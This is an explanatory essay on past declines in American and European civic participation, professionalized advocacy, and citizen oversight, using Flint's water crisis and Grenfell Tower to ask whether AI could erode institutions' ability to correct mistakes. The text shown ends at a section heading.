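# Past declines in civic participation and what they suggest about AI

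## How do citizens help institutions notice and correct their mistakes?

Civic participation is what people do, outside paid work and private life, to run, influence or watch over the institutions they share. It includes voting, joining an association, attending a council meeting, volunteering, complaining about the water and serving on a jury. Several times since the nineteenth century, large numbers of people have stopped doing some of this work, or lost access to it, as paid professionals or a new technology took over. How did this affect institutions' ability to catch their own errors, and could artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar effect? The historical evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from the United States. The question matters now because AI does a growing share of the reading, writing and judging that citizens and officials used to do. Some researchers expect people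 to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their labour and judgement, a hypothesis known as gradual disempowerment.

Disengagement here means a lasting fall in civic participation, whether people chose to withdraw or were shut out. Professionalization is the transfer of a civic task from ordinary members or residents to paid specialists. It can cause disengagement but doesn't always, and the specialists may well do the task better. A misaligned system is an institution or an AI system that persistently produces outcomes the people it serves would reject if they understood them. "Persistently" excludes bad decisions that officials soon reverse. "If they understood them" includes harmful systems that people live with for a long time without knowing they are harmful.

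### Four steps

Self-correction is an institution's capacity to find out that it is failing or doing harm, and to change course. Someone has to notice the fault and report it to a person who can act. If the report changes nothing, people have to organise. If officials still refuse, people have to force a change through a court, an election or some other means that officials cannot ignore.

Officials can notice mistakes, report them, organise and compel corrections among themselves, and in well-run places they mostly do. Ordinary people add something different at each step. They notice mistakes because the harm reaches them directly, through the water they drink or the building they live in. They report mistakes because they have a reason to spend an evening on the phone. To organise, they rely on social capital, meaning the networks, habits of cooperation and trust that let people act together.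 To compel a correction, they can vote, sue and serve on juries, whatever officials think of them.

Flint, a poor and mostly African-American city in Michigan, suffered lead poisoning after state-appointed managers switched its water supply to the Flint River. The managers kept using the river while residents complained about the water's taste, smell and colour and its effects on their health, as Bridge Michigan's *Flint report offers damning verdict state emergency manager law* recounts. In February 2015, a test at the home of LeeAnne Walters, a mother with ailing children, found so much lead that an employee summed up the result with "WOW!!!!" Meanwhile, the city's own tests used a method that understated exposure and kept its overall figures technically within the legal limit, according to the University of Iowa's *Background on the Flint Water Crisis*.

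Residents achieved very little by reporting problems. The Michigan Civil Rights Commission's *Flint Water Crisis Report* records that on July 22, 2015, the governor's chief of staff noted that people in Flint did not believe anyone was hearing their complaints. By then Walters had turned to Marc Edwards, a Virginia Tech professor who had worked on an earlier lead crisis in Washington, DC. Edwards needed at least 100 water tests at $70 each. An emergency National Science Foundation grant allowed for 300 kits, and New Security Beat describes church groups and other residents handing them out, sometimes door to door. Edwards reported very high lead levels on August 27. On September 24 a local doctor, Mona Hanna-Attisha, reported the same in children's blood. Five days later the *Detroit Free Press* published its own analysis of the blood tests, and the county issued a health advisory.

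The state changed course in early October, but the pipes were still in the ground. In January 2016 a resident, a group of pastors and two national advocacy organisations, including NRDC, sued the city and state officials. They wanted a court order to replace every lead service line at no cost to residents, and proper treatment and monitoring of the water, according to NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*. They won a settlement but had to return to court six times in six years to enforce it, according to NRDC's *Flint Finishes Lead Pipe Replacement in Historic Milestone*. The settlement work, which covered more than 11,000 lines, ended in July 2025. Crews had found roughly 500 more lines along the way, and the State of Michigan's *Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon Mark Milestone, Completed Lead Service Line Replacement in Flint* (2026) announced in August 2026 that those had been replaced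 too, eleven and a half years after the test at Walters' house.

Residents and professionals both helped expose the lead in Flint's water. The federal Environmental Protection Agency had told water staff in February 2015 that they should have a corrosion programme, and it confirmed high lead levels in June. Residents supplied the complaints, the water samples and a plaintiff, while a professor, a doctor, a newspaper and some lawyers supplied credibility and legal force. The official task force that investigated the crisis credited both groups, and wrote of "the critical role played by engaged Flint citizens", as Egan reported in *Task force slams Snyder administration on Flint water*. How much each group mattered is a judgement, because nobody can know what would have happened without one of them.

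### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists' standard terms for the first two steps come from McCubbins and Schwartz (1984). In "police patrol" oversight, a central authority looks for violations itself, through hearings, audits and inspections. In "fire alarm" oversight, it waits for the people affected by an agency's decisions to complain, and then responds. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* argues that the US Congress seemed to put little effort into watching federal agencies because it relied on fire alarms, which take less effort. On this account, a lack of hearings does not prove that Congress has lost control of the agencies.

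Unlike police patrols, fire alarms rely on private individuals and groups to do the searching. Raustiala (2004), in *Police Patrols & Fire Alarms in the NAAEC*, points out that this shifts the cost from governments to those people and gives governments information that inspectors lack. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, notes that the prospect of an alarm also deters some misbehaviour.

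Bawn's main concern, though, is whether anyone should believe the alarm, since the people who sound it are by definition interested parties. In Arthur Lupia and McCubbins's model, which Bawn discusses, a legislator can trust a complaint if it took effort or money to make, if the complainer would suffer for lying, or if the complainer is known to want what the legislator wants. Organised groups do well on this test because they already have the expertise to see what an agency's proposal would do, and they have a reputation to protect. Unorganised people have to spend effort just to understand the proposal, and no one has a record of whether they tell the truth. A trade association of polluters can assess a draft rule on the day it comes out, while the people living downwind have to study it first. So well before an association organises a protest, it makes its members' complaints better informed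 and easier to believe.

A neighbourhood that sends in few complaints may have few problems, or it may have many that residents don't report. Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, compared complainants with the recorded victims of companies that US law enforcement had acted against, and found much lower complaint rates in heavily minority areas. If an agency assumes that people who don't complain are satisfied, its mistakes will therefore be concentrated in neighbourhoods where people complain less.

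Later work has weakened the idea that Congress mostly waits for citizens and groups to raise alarms. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies, and Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that Congress oversees the executive more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. This monitoring can therefore make up for some lost alarms, though how much is an empirical question. Hall and Miler (2008) add that alarms sometimes achieve nothing unless an individual legislator decides to step in.

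### Exit and voice

Many dissatisfied people simply leave, although both models assume they will complain. The economist Albert Hirschman named the two responses in 1970: exit, when a customer or member goes elsewhere, and voice, when they stay and try to get things changed. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* treats exit as generally requiring no sacrifice, except where loyalty holds a person back, and voice as requiring time, effort and sometimes money. Most dissatisfied people will therefore leave if leaving is easy.

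In a competitive market, it may be fine for customers to leave instead of complaining, because a firm that loses them has reason to find out why. Hirschman worried about institutions that don't depend on keeping any particular person. When a public school gets worse, the parents who care most about quality are often the first to move their children to a private school, and they are the same parents who would have complained at meetings. The school stays open, and its officials hear fewer complaints, which they may even welcome. Hirschman called this kind of institution a "lazy monopoly". In a passage quoted by Washington Monthly, he suggested that those who run one may have an interest in giving a limited way out to people whose complaints would be uncomfortable. Flint's residents could hardly leave their water system, but a family that can afford bottled water can partly leave it while still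 paying the water bill.

Critics have complained that Hirschman never worked out how the difficulty of exit and voice combines with the strength of loyalty to determine how people respond, and some have found the empirical support disappointing. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) provides a cleaner test. It presents a formal model in which customers are more likely to speak up in concentrated markets, where they have fewer alternatives, and tests it on tweets sent to major US airlines. The airlines received more tweets when service got worse. But tweeting takes almost no effort, so the result may not apply to something as slow as a campaign about a water supply.

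Hirschman later decided that he had underrated voice, partly because the effort of speaking up can become a benefit for people who like taking part. They go to meetings for company or for the cause, so they are already there when something goes wrong.

### How many people does it take to spot a fault?

A small calculation, purely an illustration, shows what numbers contribute to the first step. Suppose that each of *n* residents independently has a 1% chance of spotting a fault. The chance that one given resident misses it is 0.99, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance that at least one person spots it is

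1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each resident paying attention has an independent 1% chance of spotting a fault, the chance that at least one of them spots it is about 87% with 200 residents and 39% with 50. The chance that at least two people spot it also matters, because officials may not believe a lone complainer.

| Residents paying attention | At least one spots the fault | At least two spot it |
|---|---|---|
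| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 200 | 87% | 60% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the number of people watching an institution falls from 200 to 50, the chance that anyone notices a mistake drops by a bit more than half, and the chance that at least two people notice it and can corroborate each other drops by more than five-sixths. A fall from 1,000 to 200 does much less damage. A large fall in participation can therefore have little effect on whether mistakes are noticed if plenty of people remain, while a smaller fall can be serious if it leaves only a few.

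This holds only if residents find out about the fault independently. If all 200 residents know about their water only from the same city bulletin, and the bulletin has a 1% chance of revealing the fault, the chance that anyone finds out is 1%, and it would still be 1% with 200,000 readers. If the residents draw on ten independent sources, each with the same 1% chance of revealing the fault, the chance that anyone finds out rises only to about 10%.

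An institution's leaders can be as badly misinformed as residents. According to Michigan Public's *Flint task force report says Gov. Snyder relied on bad information* (2016), one of the task force's main findings on Flint was that the governor's office kept relying on incorrect information from two state departments despite outside experts' evidence and months of complaints from citizens. The office changed course only when the departments admitted the problem. The 300 test kits mattered because they gave Flint a second source of information about its water.

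Putting residents in charge does little to correct mistakes if they aren't told what is going wrong. Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, burned on June 14, 2017, and 72 people died. The organisation that managed the building belonged to its members, all of them tenants or leaseholders. Its rules gave residents' representatives a majority on the board and required the chair to be one of them. Yet the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) found many instances in which the board never received important information. The chief executive relied entirely on two members of staff to judge which fire safety matters the board should hear about.

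### When noticing is not enough

After someone notices a mistake, people still have to report it, organise and compel the institution to correct it, and the probabilities of these steps multiply. If the chance of noticing is 87% and each of the other three steps succeeds half the time, the chance of a correction is about 11%. If any step is impossible, the chance is zero, however many people are watching.

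Some Grenfell residents noticed problems, reported them and organised. Edward Daffarn started an action group in 2010 and a blog in 2012, and raised concerns about fire safety. Inside Housing's *KCTMO responsible for chronic and systemic safety failings before Grenfell fire* quotes the Inquiry as saying that the managers regarded some residents as "militant troublemakers". When the managers refurbished the tower, they consulted residents through surveys that left out important matters, according to Inside Housing's *A culture of concealment that started at the top*. The Housing Ombudsman, which handles tenants' complaints, later reminded landlords in its *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report* (2024) that complaints give them early warning, but nothing had forced Grenfell's managers to act on the warnings they received.

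Sometimes the rules limit what citizens' complaints can achieve. Raustiala studied a side agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement that let any resident or group in Canada, Mexico or the United States allege that one of the three governments was failing to enforce its own environmental law. But the three environment ministers voted on whether officials should compile a factual record of the case, and voted again on whether to make it public. Between 1995 and the time Raustiala wrote, people filed 43 submissions, which led to nine completed factual records. In Flint the state had gone further by replacing local elected decision-makers with its own managers, so residents could not force a response by threatening to vote out the people who chose the river as the city's water source.

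### Two different losses

An institution can lose outside scrutiny in two ways. Fewer residents may vote, join groups, attend meetings or complain. Or fewer people may be paid to watch it, such as reporters and the staff of advocacy groups. Seifter (2018) found that watchdog groups and the press, which is shrinking at the state level, often follow US state agencies less closely than federal ones. Paid scrutiny can fall while turnout holds steady, and residents can stop attending council meetings even in a city with a healthy newspaper.

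When reporters and watchdog staff leave, noticing and reporting mistakes probably suffer most, because residents lose an independent source and someone whom officials find hard to dismiss. When residents themselves withdraw, a newspaper may still print the story, but there are probably fewer people to carry test kits from door to door or put their names on a lawsuit. Research on local newspaper closures is therefore evidence about the loss of paid watchers, and applying it to the withdrawal of citizens requires further argument.

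## Did civic participation really decline?

Scholars disagree about how far ordinary people have withdrawn from civic life. The best-known argument for a decline is the political scientist Robert Putnam's *Bowling Alone* (2000), which holds that Americans became steadily more involved in their communities for the first two-thirds of the twentieth century and steadily less involved after that. One of its examples is the Sertoma club in Little Rock, Arkansas, which helped people with hearing and speech impairments. Nearly fifty people came to its weekly lunch in the mid-1980s, and seven a decade later. Putnam found that in most such groups, old members weren't leaving any faster than before, but new ones had stopped joining.

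### What Putnam counted

The decline of a few clubs is weak evidence of a general decline in civic participation, so Putnam looked for independent sources that showed the same trend. The most informative were polls by the Roper organisation, which roughly every month from 1973 to 1994 showed people a list of twelve civic activities and asked which they had done in the past year. The polls covered more than 400,000 interviews, and all twelve activities became less common over the period.

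| Activity in the past year | Change in the share of people doing it, 1973–74 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|
| Served as an officer of a club or organisation | −42% |
| Worked for a political party | −42% |
| Served on a committee of a local organisation | −39% |
| Attended a public meeting on town or school affairs | −35% |
| Wrote to a member of Congress | −23% |
| Signed a petition | −22% |
| Held or ran for political office | −16% |
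| Wrote a letter to a newspaper | −14% |

These are relative changes, so a fall from 10% of people to 5% would appear as −50%. The share of Americans who did none of the twelve things rose from 46% to 64%.

The activities that declined most are the ones that need other people. A person can write to a newspaper alone, but a committee needs several members, so each one who drops out gives the others less reason to attend. Of the habits that help a society correct its problems, organising declined much faster than reporting them.

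Other sources also show a decline. Putnam's 1996 article *The Strange Disappearance of Civic America* cites diaries in which people recorded everything they did in a day. The time they gave to clubs and organisations fell by about half between 1965 and 1985. Records show that membership of groups as different as the Elks, the Red Cross and parent-teacher associations fell by 25% to 50% over two or three decades. Participation fell even though Americans were getting more schooling, which strongly predicts joining. Putnam estimated that rising education alone should have increased participation by 15–20%.

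Critics such as the journalist Nicholas Lemann replied that people had moved to new activities, and that youth soccer was growing while bowling leagues shrank. That may explain why particular clubs struggled, but it doesn't explain the Roper results well, because Roper asked about committee service in any local organisation, new or old.

Turnout is the weakest evidence of decline among Putnam's data series. He reports that 62.8% of voting-age Americans voted for president in 1960 and 48.9% in 1996. But the voting-age population includes non-citizens and, in many states, people barred from voting because of criminal convictions, and both groups grew. In 2001 the political scientists Michael McDonald and Samuel Popkin recalculated turnout as a share of eligible voters and found almost no downward trend after 1972. Turnout did fall in the 1960s, but much of the apparent decline after that came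 from counting people who couldn't vote.

### Why meetings matter

Putnam cared about lunches and bowling leagues because they build social capital. People in the network hear about jobs and get help when they are ill, and bystanders benefit too. If neighbours keep an eye on one another's houses, a resident who never speaks to them is still less likely to be burgled. People also come to expect that a favour done for one neighbour will be returned by another, which makes cooperation easier because nobody has to repay each favour immediately.

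Bonding social capital ties similar people together, as in a church reading group, and is better for mutual support. Bridging social capital connects people who differ in class, race or religion, and is better for reaching information and allies elsewhere. Flint residents needed both. Church groups could hand out water tests because their members already knew one another, but LeeAnne Walters also had to find a professor in Virginia. Social capital can serve bad ends too. Putnam notes that Timothy McVeigh relied on a network of friends when he bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City.

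### Who or what was to blame

Putnam attributed about half of the decline to generational replacement. Americans born between about 1910 and 1940 joined, voted and trusted more than those born later, and as they died, participation would have fallen even if no living person had changed their habits. At the same level of education, people born in the early 1920s belonged to about 1.9 groups each, and people born in the late 1960s to about 1.1. Putnam also followed people born in the same years through surveys from 1972 to 1994 and found that their membership more often fell than rose, which is evidence against explaining the gap by people joining more groups as they get older.

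He attributed another 25% to electronic entertainment, above all television; 10% to pressures of time and money, including those on two-career families; and 10% to suburban sprawl and commuting. With the generational share, these add up to 95%, but the generational and television effects overlap by 10 to 15 points because the less civic generations were the ones that grew up with television. That leaves 15–20% unexplained.

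These percentages are rough judgements, and Putnam's own view had shifted. In his 1996 article, he had ruled out both work and the suburbs as causes, because people who worked longer hours took part more and joining had fallen just as much in small towns as in big cities. Generational replacement shows who stopped joining but not why, and he later described it as more of an accounting device than a cause. The case against television relied partly on timing, since the share of homes with a set rose from about 10% in 1950 to 90% in 1959. It also relied on the fact that heavy viewers joined less than otherwise similar people. But the causation may run the other way, with loneliness leading people to watch more television, and experiments with television can test this more directly. The sociologist Theda Skocpol put more weight on the associations themselves, whose leaders had come to rely on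 professional staff instead of members.

### Schudson's reply

The sociologist Michael Schudson replied to Putnam in *What If Civic Life Didn't Die?*, questioning whether the data measured participation adequately. His broader objection was that participation in earlier periods had often meant something much less admirable. His 1990s American Heritage article, *Is Our Civic Life Really in Decline?*, describes an election in colonial Virginia, where only white men with property could vote. The leading landowner and the clergyman announced their choices aloud in front of the sheriff and the candidates, who came from prominent local families. The other voters then did the same, and the candidates treated their supporters to rum punch. Voting of this kind reaffirmed who was in charge and gave officials little reason to fear being corrected.

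By the 1850s, parties ran elections like festivals. A party worker might walk a man to the polls, hand him a printed ballot he didn't need to be able to read, and give him a dollar or two. Turnout was very high, but voters were mostly showing loyalty to their party. Reformers later made voting private and better informed, and turnout fell.

Meanwhile, participation through the courts grew. Schudson (1998), in *Changing Concepts of Democracy*, points out that civil liberties or civil rights figured in two of the Supreme Court's 160 opinions in 1935, and in 66 of 132 in 1989. Before the late 1930s, people went to court to settle disputes with neighbours and seldom to challenge the government. Roper's twelve activities don't include suing, so a survey like Roper's would have missed the lawsuit that got Flint's pipes replaced.

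Schudson is right about exclusion. Poll taxes, literacy tests and violence kept nearly all Black southerners from voting until the 1960s, and Putnam agrees that the 1950s were no golden age. But exclusion can't explain the decline that Roper recorded, which began after the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and appeared in every region, among men and women, and among Black and white people.

Schudson also proposed judging today's citizens by a different standard, the "monitorial citizen". Like a parent beside a swimming pool, this person watches for trouble while doing something else, and acts if it appears. Schudson thought it unreasonable to expect people to be experts on every public question, just as they aren't expected to pasteurise their own milk. This is close to fire-alarm oversight. If it describes people accurately, an empty council chamber is not a problem, because residents will come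 when they need to.

Schudson and Putnam disagree about whether citizens who respond to an alarm can do anything once they arrive. Both use the example of Paul Revere, who rode through Massachusetts in 1775 to warn that British troops were coming. For Schudson, the ride shows that a headline is enough to rouse people. Putnam, drawing on the historian David Hackett Fischer, replies that Revere's warning worked only where villages already had well-organised militias, and that towns without them sent nobody to fight, however patriotic their residents were.

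Putnam's argument is stronger for problems that take many people to fix. One adult can pull a child out of a pool but can't fix a city's water supply alone. Schudson doesn't think isolated individuals can manage, though. He ended the same talk by insisting that democracy needs expertise, and institutions that stand between private people and the government. The remaining dispute is whether those institutions need many active members, or whether a competent staff and an alert public are enough.

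### The return of the voters

The 2020 edition of *Bowling Alone*, published in October, described voting since 2000 as going up and down, "though basically down". The next month, turnout reached 66.4% of eligible voters (Voronoi, *Early data suggests turnout dropped more than 4% from 2020*, 2024), the highest in more than a century.

| Election | Share of eligible voters who voted |
|---|---|
| 2014 midterm | 37% |
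| 2018 midterm | 50% |
| 2020 presidential | 66% |
| 2022 midterm | 46% |
| 2024 presidential | 64% |
| 2026 midterm | 49% (preliminary) |

The 2024 figure comes from the University of Florida Election Lab's *2024 General Election Turnout*. Political Wire's *Historic Voter Turnout Powered Democrats’ Blue Wave* (2026) puts turnout in November 2026 at 49%, the second-highest midterm rate in more than a century, after 2018. About 124.3 million people voted, according to the League of Women Voters (2026), compared with about 112 million in 2022.

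Turnout estimates vary by method. For 2022, New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) reports a Census Bureau estimate of 52.2% of adult citizens, well above the 46% in the table. The Census Bureau asks people whether they voted, and some nonvoters say they did. Both methods show turnout moving in the same direction. *Who shows up to the midterms?* (Joey C., 2026) reports that midterm turnout in the Census series has averaged 48% since 1980, and both 2018 and 2022 were above that.

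The most common explanation for the rebound is Donald Trump. Choi Ran's report for the Korean outlet iNews24 (2026) cites the Democratic strategist Tom Bonier, who says Trump brought out both supporters and opponents. It also cites the Republican pollster Daron Shaw, who points to occasional voters angry about the economy, the war with Iran and petrol prices. Zogby, in *Will 2026 Midterm Voter Turnout Surge or Cave?*, blames polarisation more generally, because people who see the other party as a threat have a strong reason to vote. Competition probably helped too, as turnout averaged 52% in states with close Senate races in 2026.

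Voting has also become more convenient. Almost half of voters in 2022 cast their ballots early or by mail. Convenience alone is a weak explanation for higher turnout, though, because states made registration much easier between the 1960s and the 1990s and turnout did not recover. If fear and anger are the main cause, turnout could drop again when politics calms down.

The rebound does count against Putnam's forecast that each new generation would vote less than the one before. Turnout among people aged 18 to 29 is still low, but the rates of about 31% in 2018 and 27% in 2022 were the group's two highest in a midterm in thirty years, according to The Fulcrum's *Young voters participated in midterm elections at near record rate* (2022).

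### Volunteers, members and Europe's parties

Associations have had no comparable revival. In 2020, Putnam reported that involvement in membership organisations had kept falling since 2000 and that the decline of churches and unions had sped up. Gallup found that 47% of Americans belonged to a church, synagogue or mosque in 2020, down from 70% in 1999. Putnam thought a decline in friendship and informal socialising was "not proven".

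Volunteering has held up better, an exception Putnam had noted in 2000. In surveys by the Census Bureau and AmeriCorps, the federal volunteering agency, 30% of Americans had volunteered through an organisation in the year before September 2019. The share fell to 23% in 2021, during the pandemic, and recovered to 28% in 2023. But this measure counts someone who packs boxes at a food bank once a year the same as someone who has run it for a decade, so a steady rate can hide a large change in how much people do together.

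In Europe, the clearest decline was in political party membership, which the political scientist Peter Mair described in *Ruling the Void* (2013). British parties had about 1.7 million members in 1980 and just over half a million in 2008. Mair and two colleagues found that fewer than 5% of voters across 27 European democracies belonged to a party by the late 2000s. Earlier totals are rough because parties counted their own members and had reason to overstate the numbers, but the fall is too large and widespread to be explained by inaccurate counts.

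Mair thought the withdrawal was mutual, with citizens retreating into private life and party leaders into government, where public money and professional campaigners made members less necessary. Turnout in western Europe fell too, though by much less than membership. The American parties followed a similar path before 2000. They grew richer, hired more staff and contacted voters more often, but increasingly through paid phone banks instead of visits from neighbours.

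### What a count of votes leaves out

Participation fell most in activities where people regularly meet and share work: committees, public meetings, local party work and church membership. Voting in America fell and then rose. People have used the courts more, and they gave money to campaigns more often, at least between the 1960s and the 1980s. The amount of volunteering changed less than these did, though the type of volunteering people do may have changed more.

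Voter turnout isn't a reliable measure of other kinds of civic participation. Putnam observes that voting isn't strictly a form of social capital, because a person can do it alone. Suppose 49% of eligible adults vote in each of two towns. In one, several hundred people sit on committees, know who has keys to the school hall and have worked with people they dislike, while in the other nobody does any of this. The two towns could produce identical election results for years. But if the water became unsafe, residents of the first town could call a meeting that week, and residents of the second would need longer because they would first have to find one another.

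## What happened when professional staff replaced members in civic associations?

For about a century, many Americans learned to run meetings in membership federations, which are national associations built from local chapters whose members meet, elect officers and pay dues. The Elks, the American Legion and the General Federation of Women's Clubs all worked this way. Skocpol, in *Voice and Inequality* (2004), counts more than two dozen federations that each enrolled between 1% and 12% of American adults in 1955. Over the next few decades most of them shrank, while organisations run by paid staff multiplied.

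### Inside a federation

People usually joined a chapter because a friend asked them. Some wanted company or recreation, and others wanted help in hard times. They didn't need political opinions to join, though they might form some later. Many federations copied the structure of American government, so members learned the rules of debate, voted for officers and saw why shared services need dues. A good chapter treasurer could become chapter president, then win office in the district, the state and eventually the national organisation.

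The largest federations had 15,000 to 17,000 chapters, and each chapter needed 12 to 18 officers and committee leaders a year, so a single federation could have 180,000 to 300,000 posts to fill. A writer in 1892 joked that the United States was "a nation of presidents". Skocpol's research group estimates that 3% to 5% of American adults held a leadership role in one of the 20 largest federations in 1955.

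The federations had too many posts to fill with lawyers and doctors alone, so clerks and factory workers ran meetings too, and a professional who wanted higher office had to win their respect. Half to two-thirds of the 20 largest associations of the 1950s also took part in legislative campaigns or public crusades. The Fraternal Order of Eagles, best known for its lodges, championed Social Security. A chapter already had a list of names, some money, and officers who knew their counterparts in the state capital, which is much of what people need to organise against a failing institution.

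### More groups, fewer chapters

The number of national associations grew from about 6,000 in 1960 to about 23,000 in 1990. The share working on social welfare or public affairs rose from 6% to 17%, or from roughly 360 groups to roughly 3,900. Many of the new organisations were law groups or think tanks with no members at all. Others had supporters who sent money by post and never met. Meanwhile, blue-collar unions and chapter-based federations lost members faster than elite professional societies did.

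Even the new groups that had chapters had far fewer of them. In an essay for The American Prospect, Skocpol compares the General Federation of Women's Clubs with the National Organization for Women. The federation had 826,000 members in 15,168 local clubs in 1955, while the newer group had about 280,000 members and 800 chapters at its peak in 1993. That is a third of the members but only a nineteenth of the chapters. The federation averaged about 54 women per club, so if each club had just 12 officers, more than one member in five held a post at any time.

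The biggest new association, the American Association of Retired Persons, attracted more than 33 million people largely by offering commercial discounts. Only 5% to 10% of them belonged to a chapter, and members didn't control the organisation democratically.

### The senators who stopped joining

Putnam stressed generational replacement, but Skocpol thinks the change was more sudden and that educated, well-connected people led it. Her best evidence comes from Massachusetts, which has asked its state officials every year since 1920 which organisations they belong to. In *Disconnection and Reorganization*, Skocpol, Cobb and Klofstad (2005) recorded the answers of all 40 state senators at five-year intervals.

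From the 1920s to 1960, at least four-fifths of the senators listed a fraternal, veterans' or other fellowship group that crossed class lines. After 1965 they began to drop such groups. Until then, at least 70% had listed two or more, but by the 1990s fewer than half did. Instead, they listed charity boards, cultural institutions and other bodies without members. The share of senators listing two or more of these rose from 5% or less before 1960 to at least 40% after 1980.

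Age alone can't account for this. Among senators with the same birth year, party, sex and type of occupation, the share of listed groups that were cross-class or working-class was about 26 percentage points lower for those who took office after 1965. Birth year also mattered, as Putnam would expect. But senators also left the American Legion, the Veterans of Foreign Wars and the Elks faster than other Massachusetts men did.

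Senators chose which memberships to list publicly, so their lists may not reflect how they spent their time. Skocpol and colleagues found a shift at about the same time in Maine, North Carolina and Illinois, so Massachusetts probably wasn't an exception, but four states may not represent the whole country. Belonging to the same lodge as a machinist also doesn't prove that a senator listened to him. The lists do show that politicians stopped advertising ties to groups where they might have met machinists.

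### Why the change came when it did

Skocpol doesn't think any single cause was enough to produce the shift from members to professional staff. The Vietnam War divided educated young men from the older men who ran veterans' and fraternal groups, and made the groups' patriotic rituals less appealing.

The movements for racial and sexual equality did more damage, and the federations were largely to blame. Nearly all the fellowship federations excluded people by race, in their rules or in practice, and most separated men from women. In a 1997 survey, 90% of Americans said they would be very unlikely to join a group with a history of racial discrimination, and 58% said the same of a group that admitted only one sex. Women were also moving into paid work, which left them less time to organise their own clubs or help run men's clubs.

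Racial exclusion weakens any simple claim that member-run organisations are good at correcting themselves. Members could vote out a bad treasurer, but the people harmed by a colour bar weren't members and had no vote. National federations had also compromised with white southerners to stay together. Activists who couldn't wait for a majority of members to agree often built new organisations with small groups of leaders.

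Changes in the federal government gave those organisations reasons to hire professional staff. Federal courts became more open to class actions, Congress took on thousands of staff, and new agencies wrote detailed rules. After a 1969 law required federal agencies to prepare environmental impact statements, environmental groups needed people who could read and influence the statements. New associations tended to form after major laws passed, as women's and minority groups did after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so the growth in lobbying was partly a result of the government's own actions.

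Founders also paid for all this without dues. When Marian Wright Edelman started the Children's Defense Fund, she got grants from foundations and recruited researchers and lobbyists. John Gardner launched Common Cause with money from wealthy friends and bought mailing lists to find small donors. Such donors suited managers because they "contribute without 'meddling'", a phrase Skocpol quotes from two other researchers.

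Vietnam and American race relations can't explain why European parties also lost members, so the causes involving money and staff probably apply more widely. Federations were still possible, though. The National Right to Life Committee, the Christian Coalition and the National Rifle Association all built or expanded large chapter networks in the same period, often recruiting through churches or gun clubs. Skocpol suggests that conservatives kept organising locally because they felt shut out of Washington. She finds only one comparable liberal case, the National Education Association, a teachers' union.

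### What the professionals won

Professional advocates achieved a great deal. In another essay in The American Prospect, Skocpol summarises research by the political scientist Jeffrey Berry, who found that citizens' groups run by professionals put environmental and other quality-of-life issues on the agenda and increasingly beat business in Congress. Professionals brought expertise to subjects where volunteers would struggle, and they spoke for people whom the old federations had ignored or excluded. In Flint, NRDC's lawyers helped residents win and enforce the pipe settlement.

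But Berry also found that liberal citizens' groups concentrated on issues that appealed to their middle-class supporters, and that these groups' gains crowded out unions and others who spoke for blue-collar workers. Around 1980, about 16% of the electorate had a college degree, but graduates were heavily over-represented in six of the seven advocacy groups for which Skocpol found figures. The exception, the National Wildlife Federation, had a fairly dense network of state and local chapters.

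Schlozman's *Louder Chorus — Same Accent* reports that the number of organisations active in Washington politics more than doubled between 1991 and 2011. Business interests made up a majority throughout, and organisations speaking for the less privileged never exceeded 3%. An institution that relies on such groups for warnings will hear a lot about some kinds of harm and very little about others.

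### Two laws, fifty years apart

Skocpol compares two popular proposals to show what was lost when the federations declined. The first was the GI Bill. In 1944, university presidents and liberal officials favoured a limited education programme for returning soldiers. The American Legion drafted a far more generous bill, which offered veterans up to four years of education after high school, as well as mortgages and business loans. Thousands of local Legion posts campaigned for it, and could put pressure on conservative congressmen in their own districts. The Legion also had a selfish motive, because it wanted the 16 million Americans who served in the war as members.

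In 1993–94, President Bill Clinton proposed health insurance for everyone. Professional and advocacy groups influenced the drafting, and the plan became too complicated for most people to follow. Mass associations took little part in the fight over the plan, hundreds of business and professional groups lobbied against it, and it failed.

Two cases can illustrate this argument but not prove it. Skocpol chose one success and one failure, and they differed in many ways besides the associations involved. Veterans had just fought a war, and paying for their education didn't threaten a powerful industry.

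The 1940s are a counterexample, because national health insurance failed then too, when the federations were near their height. The Social Security Administration's *The Evolution of Medicare* recounts that the first major bill died in committee during the war. President Harry Truman revived the idea, which Time reported had majority support in polls throughout the decade, including 74% in one. The American Medical Association responded by charging each of its 142,000 members $25 to fund a $4 million campaign, according to The New Republic's *Give 'em health, Harry*.

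Alsan and Neberai (2024), in *Why Doesn't the United States Have National Health Insurance?*, find that the campaign against Truman's plan reduced support for it. A public relations firm ran the campaign, with advertisements that linked private insurance to "freedom". Alsan and Neberai also describe how doctors made the case in person to their patients and to civic organisations. A group can use the power it gains from local organisation to block a correction as easily as to demand one. The doctors' association had dues-paying members in towns across the country, and it used them to help defeat a reform that most voters wanted.

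Comparisons within a single period are more informative. The sociologist John McCarthy compared the two sides of the abortion debate when polls showed more support for the pro-choice side. The pro-life side's influence on legislation was far out of proportion to its numbers, and McCarthy attributed this to its base in existing institutions and networks. Pro-choice groups relied more on professional staff and direct mail.

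In *Naming the Problem*, Skocpol (2013) similarly compares two campaigns under President Barack Obama. Health reform passed in 2010, while a bill to cap carbon emissions and let companies trade permits failed. The climate campaign's main backers bargained mainly with businesses, which they expected to deliver Republican votes, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation to fight global warming* (2013). Health reformers combined lobbying with large-scale local organising.

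The health and climate bills came before the same Congress and president, but they differed in more than organising. Loewentheil credits the health campaign's organising but also points to public opinion and Obama's stronger stand on health. *Why the climate bill failed*, a Grist article by someone who worked at the Environmental Defense Fund, agrees that environmentalists failed to anticipate the Tea Party but argues that Skocpol gives too little weight to the recession, Obama's priorities and well-funded opponents. Local organisation probably helps a popular proposal to pass. But health reform passed in 2010, long after the old federations had declined, so it didn't require a revival of the lodges.

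### Did the new groups push out the old ones?

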